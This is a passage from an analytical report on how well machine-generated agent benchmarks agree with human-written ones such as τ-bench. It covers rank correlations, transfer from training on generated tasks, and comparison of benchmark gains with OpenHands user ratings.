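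### Why human-written tasks got low ratings

The airline tasks of τ³-Bench scored about as low as those by the two smaller Llama models, as mentioned earlier. Koren and colleagues had Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-5.4 judge them:

| Metric | Claude-4.5-Sonnet | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Description alignment | 3.50 | 4.54 |
| Policy alignment | 5.28 | 3.80 |
| Violations per task | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Violation coverage | 0.31 | 0.46 |

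Much of this comes from the judges' instructions. The policy judge lowers the score for every required step that the expected behaviour omits, so τ³-Bench's short answer keys lose points even when they are correct. There was little need to write out each step in those keys, because the τ-bench family relies mainly on a final-state check.

The violation figures aren't fully comparable either. All τ³-Bench tasks share one large database, so the judges didn't see the relevant records. If only the database shows that a customer's ticket can't be changed, a request to change it looks harmless to them. τ³-Bench also has half as many airline tasks as each generated benchmark, which makes it harder to reach three tasks per rule.

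The two coverage figures are consistent with a list of 13 rules, of which the judges found 4 covered for one figure and 6 for the other. Koren and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the rules are not challenged by any task, but a rule also counts as uncovered if only one or two tasks challenge it. The figures still give the maintainers a good reason to check the uncovered rules, but they are not good evidence that a small Llama model writes tasks as well as people do. The metrics seem safe to use only for comparing benchmarks of the same format.

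### Agreement with the ranking on human-written tasks

A more direct test is to run the same agents on generated and human-written tasks. Levi and Kadar did this in January 2025 with six models that are now long out of date. IntellAgent generated 1,000 tasks for each of τ-bench's two environments. The table gives each model's success rate on τ-bench and on the generated tasks, in per cent, and the difference in percentage points.

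| Agent | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46 → 70 (+24) | 69 → 71 (+2) |
| GPT-4o | 44 → 70 (+26) | 51 → 68 (+17) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34 → 63 (+29) | 43 → 58 (+15) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 → 55 (+25) | 46 → 62 (+16) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28 → 53 (+25) | 44 → 56 (+12) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 21 → 40 (+19) | 31 → 48 (+17) |

Levi and Kadar report correlations of 0.98 for the airline scores and 0.92 for the retail scores. The rank correlations, calculated from the table, are about 0.99 and 0.94. The models rank in the same order except that the top two tie on the generated airline tasks, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, one point apart on τ-bench's retail tasks, swap places on the generated ones.

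These numbers depend heavily on which models take part. Suppose two benchmarks measure the same ability, and each also shifts every agent's score by an unrelated amount of its own. If A is the standard deviation of the agents' abilities and D that of the shifts, the expected correlation is

A² / (A² + D²)

The six models are a large and a small one from each of three companies, and their retail scores on τ-bench have a standard deviation of about 12 points. With A = 12 and D = 4, the correlation would be 144/160 = 0.90. For a group of leading agents with A = 3, it would be 9/25 = 0.36 on the same benchmarks. A high correlation among six very different models is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark can rank the agents a builder is choosing between.

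The table also allows a check of discriminant validity. If the generated retail tasks measure something specific to retail, their ranking should match the human-written retail tasks better than the human-written airline tasks. These are the rank correlations:

| | τ-bench airline | τ-bench retail |
|---|---|---|
| Generated airline tasks | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Generated retail tasks | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The generated airline tasks pass this check, but the generated retail tasks match the human-written retail and airline tasks equally well by rank. By score, they match the airline tasks slightly better (0.95 compared with 0.92). These differences are uncertain because, with only six models, swapping two in the ranking can noticeably change the figures. But for retail, the agreement is what we would expect if both benchmarks mostly measured how strong a model is in general.

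The two benchmarks also share their policies, database structure and tools, so misleading tool documentation would affect agents in both. The comparison shows that generated tasks can rank models much as human-written ones do in the same environment, but it doesn't test whether this would hold if the environment were generated too.

### What the ranking leaves out

Two benchmarks can rank agents in the same order but show very different gaps between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 18 points on the human-written retail tasks and by only 3 on the generated ones. A shop deciding whether the better agent was worth a higher price could have reached opposite conclusions from the two benchmarks.

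The comparison neither shows self-bias nor rules it out, because GPT-4o generated the tasks, played the user and judged the conversations, and no other model generated a second set of tasks. In retail, GPT-4o gained 17 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 2, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. The two Gemini models gained 15 and 17 points, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 12. In the airline domain, GPT-4o gained 26 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 24. The measure by Yuan and colleagues, with all six models as the reference group, gives GPT-4o a self-bias of about 0.05 in retail and −0.10 in the airline domain.

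Perfect agreement isn't desirable if the new benchmark is supposed to test something new. Levi and Kadar found that all the models had trouble with rules about getting the user's consent. τ-bench doesn't assess these rules because it checks only the final database. The ranking also changes with difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro was well ahead of GPT-4o-mini on most airline tasks, but the two performed about equally on the hardest ones, so a benchmark with a larger share of hard tasks would have shown a smaller gap.

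Other comparisons are less favourable to generated tasks. Koren and colleagues cite *Efficacy of synthetic data as a benchmark*, by Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), as evidence that synthetic test data can differ from human-curated data in difficulty, representativeness and the model rankings it produces. In the AppWorld experiment by Keren and colleagues, the four agents' rankings on the original tasks and on the harder generated ones had a correlation of only 0.6, but this figure is very uncertain because it is based on only four agents and 24 original tasks.

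A matching ranking also doesn't show that the tasks are alike, since SynAE found that rankings can stay the same even when the patterns of tool calls change greatly. For a builder, the most useful comparison would involve ten or more agents of similar strength, report the gaps between their scores as well as their order, and use human-written tasks from an environment the generator has never seen.

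### Training on generated tasks

If an agent gets better at human-written tasks after training on generated ones, the generated tasks must contain something that the human-written tasks require. Three projects each trained the open model Qwen3-14B on their own generated tasks and then tested it on τ²-Bench. The table shows the model's success rate in per cent before and after training.

| Project | Retail | Telecom | Airline |
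|---|---|---|---|
| SynthAgent | 39.5 → 58.6 | 25.4 → 44.7 | 22.0 → 40.0 |
| AgentSkiller | 48.0 → 77.2 | 26.9 → 91.2 | 30.0 → 56.0 |
| Agent-World | 55.3 → 74.5 | 14.9 → 56.1 | 27.0 → 52.0 |

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SynthAgent. The gains range from 18 to 64 points, but they aren't comparable between projects, because even the untrained model's retail score differs by 16 points from one project to another. Differences in set-up probably explain this. For example, SynthAgent's tests used Kimi-K2 as the simulated user and AgentSkiller's used GPT-5.2.

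SynthAgent builds its training tasks from descriptions of people in an existing collection, Persona Hub. For each person, a model writes a workflow for a suitable task, along with a set of tools and some forbidden actions. It then rewrites the workflow as a vague request and moves the important details into private notes for the simulated user, so the agent has to ask for them. Another model makes up the tools' responses. A judge rewards the agent for the subgoals it reaches and the questions it asks, but gives no reward if the agent does something forbidden.

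Lyu and colleagues also added about 4,000 mathematics and search problems, and they tested how much each part contributed. These are the results for the smaller Qwen3-8B, with τ²-Bench averaged over its three domains:

| Training data | τ²-Bench | BFCL, multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 28.1 |
| Mathematics and search only | 28.8 | 37.9 |
| With tool tasks that spell out the steps | 28.7 | 39.1 |
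| With tool tasks that hide details | 43.3 | 42.6 |

The mathematics and search problems account for 10 of the 24.5 points gained on τ²-Bench and about two thirds of the gain on BFCL. A project that reported only the before and after scores would have credited the whole gain to its generated tool tasks. The tool tasks that spelled out the steps added almost nothing, which fits the earlier argument that an agent can pass such tasks without planning. The tool tasks that hid details added nearly 15 points on τ²-Bench but only about 5 on BFCL.

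### How shared formats weaken the evidence

The difference between those last two gains may come from the format of the tests. In τ²-Bench, a simulated user holds back information until the agent asks, as in SynthAgent's training tasks. Asking for missing information is a real skill, but an agent could also learn habits that work only with simulated users, such as asking for everything at once, which could make a person impatient.

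Sun and colleagues modeled AgentSkiller's training tasks even more closely on τ²-Bench, with a policy document, a database, tools and a user who has private instructions. They name GPT-5.2 as a model that writes the text in their pipeline, and it also played the customer in the tests, so part of the gain could come from the trained model getting used to GPT-5.2's phrasing. The trained model also learned by imitating recorded conversations, so it may have copied a stronger agent's working style. Conversations by the same agent on other tasks might have helped as well, but the study didn't test this.

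Sun and colleagues compare training on single-domain tasks with training on the full set, which adds tasks that span two domains. The single-domain tasks raised the 14B model's overall τ²-Bench score from 36.1% to 71.2%, and the full set raised it to 79.1%. They attribute the further gain to the cross-domain tasks, but the full set is also about twice as large, so more single-domain tasks might have had the same effect. On ACEBench's agent tasks, adding the cross-domain tasks made no difference to the 14B model's score and lowered the scores of the two smaller models from 76% to 68% and from 64% to 54%.

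Results on tests with a different format are more informative. *Agent-World* reports results on MCP-Mark, where agents work with five kinds of services. After training, the 14B model's score rose from 9.5% to 38.1% on a Postgres database and from 3.3% to 16.6% on files, but it stayed at 4.4% on GitHub and reached only about 4% on Notion and in a web browser. Agent-World's training environments consist of tools that read and change databases and files, so the gains were largest on tests that resembled the training. Scores on the simpler single calls in BFCL fell, in one category from 90.0% to 82.3%.

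### What transfer says about scores

Gains from training on generated tasks are evidence about what the tasks contain, but much weaker evidence about agents' scores on them. If 20% of the answer keys are wrong, an agent can still learn the right behaviour from the other 80%. But a benchmark with the same tasks would mark a perfect agent wrong on one task in five and give credit to agents that made the same mistakes as the generator.

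A successful training run doesn't prove that the same pipeline produces a valid test. In SynthAgent, one model makes up what the tools return and another judges how many subgoals the agent reached, which would be a weak basis for a leaderboard. Training on these tasks still improved the agent's performance on τ²-Bench, which has working tools.

In Agent-World, increasing the number of generated training environments from 0 to 1,978 raised the average score on four sets of established tasks from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500. The steady rise makes it less likely that the gains came from something incidental in the training. However, it is unclear from the description whether the amount of training stayed the same, so the additional environments may have helped partly by providing more practice.

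Another of its experiments comes closer to testing the scores themselves. The trained agent attempts newly generated tasks in a separate set of environments, and a model uses the failures to identify where the agent is weak. The pipeline then generates more tasks for those environments and trains the agent on them. Two rounds of this process raised the 14B model's score from 52.4% to 55.8% on BFCL and from 29.5% to 38.1% on MCP-Mark's database tasks.

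If the generated tests identify real weaknesses, training on tasks that target those weaknesses should help more than training on randomly chosen tasks. The experiment lacks this comparison, so the gains could come simply from two more rounds of training. Adding a group trained on the same number of random tasks would make the experiment a good test of whether the scores identify real weaknesses.

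### Benchmark gains and user ratings

Human-written benchmarks can also disagree with real use, so even complete agreement with them wouldn't show how well agents serve people. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) studied this with OpenHands, an open-source programming agent that about 15,000 people used for their own work in more than 36,000 sessions. After each stretch of work, the site prompted users to rate the agent from one to five stars. The researchers changed the language model behind the agent and compared the ratings.

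They then sorted the sessions into seven types of task, such as writing tests or fixing vaguely described problems, and paired each type with an established benchmark. If benchmarks predict satisfaction, users' ratings of a new model should rise most on the types of task where its benchmark score rose most. The changes in ratings and benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.66 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, and −0.11 from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5.

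Both figures are imprecise because they rest on seven types of task. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9 for the first and from about −0.8 to 0.7 for the second, so the two may not really differ. The second is also uncertain because Chen and colleagues give −0.11 in their text and −0.18 in their table, while a recalculation from the table's seven pairs gives about +0.3.

GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven types of task. The largest disagreement was in writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 did 19% better on the benchmark but users rated it about 18% lower. The breakdown by type of task doesn't include error margins, so some of the differences may be noise.

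Chen and colleagues suggest that benchmarks assume a complete task description and no further help, while real users collaborate with the agent. People sent 32% fewer messages when GPT-5 was the model, which the researchers interpret as users giving up early. People also saved their code to the shared project 16% less often, which makes that interpretation more likely than the alternative that the agent needed less help.

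Ratings don't always reflect whether the work is correct either. The people who played customers in the τ-bench studies often misjudged whether the agent had succeeded, and a programmer may give five stars to code with a hidden bug. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may not capture the quality of the work. Their results are evidence that benchmark gains and user satisfaction can diverge, but don't establish which is more accurate when they do.

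For a generated benchmark, the uncertainty adds up. If its scores have a correlation a with a human-written benchmark, and that benchmark has a correlation b with success in use, the generated benchmark's own correlation with success lies somewhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.94 and b = 0.66, the range is 0.36 to 0.88. This is only an illustration, because the two values come from different kinds of comparison, but it shows why a builder should measure agreement with real use directly and can't infer it from agreement with τ-bench.

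### Using a company's own records

Only about 5% of the OpenHands sessions had a rating. To make use of the rest, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict ratings from 15 features of a session, such as the user's mood, the number of messages and whether the agent ignored an instruction. They then combined the two kinds of data:

estimate = average human rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

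The predictions don't have to be accurate, because the rated sessions show their average error. The factor λ depends on how closely the predictions follow the human ratings, and when it is zero the predictions aren't used. With λ = 1, the formula makes the same kind of correction as the one for simulated users in the previous section. The method narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40% on average. For the change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, the interval narrowed from [−4.0%, 11.8%] to [2.0%, 8.1%], enough to conclude that users preferred the newer model.

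A shop could use the same method to check a generated benchmark against its own records. Suppose staff review 200 conversations and find that the agent handled 75% of them correctly. A judge model approves 82% of those conversations and 80% of another 10,000. With λ = 1, the estimated success rate is 75 + (80 − 82) = 73%. If the shop does this for several agents, it can see whether the benchmark ranks them in the same order as these estimates, with similar gaps between them.

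The method requires that the reviewed conversations resemble the others. This is doubtful for OpenHands, because users chose whether to leave a rating, and those who did had sent more messages. Chen and colleagues found only small differences in the other features, but satisfaction itself may affect who leaves a rating, and they can't see how satisfied users were in the unrated sessions. A shop can avoid this problem by choosing the 200 conversations at random. It should also assign customers to agents at random, since an agent that gets mostly parcel questions will look better than one that gets mostly refund requests.
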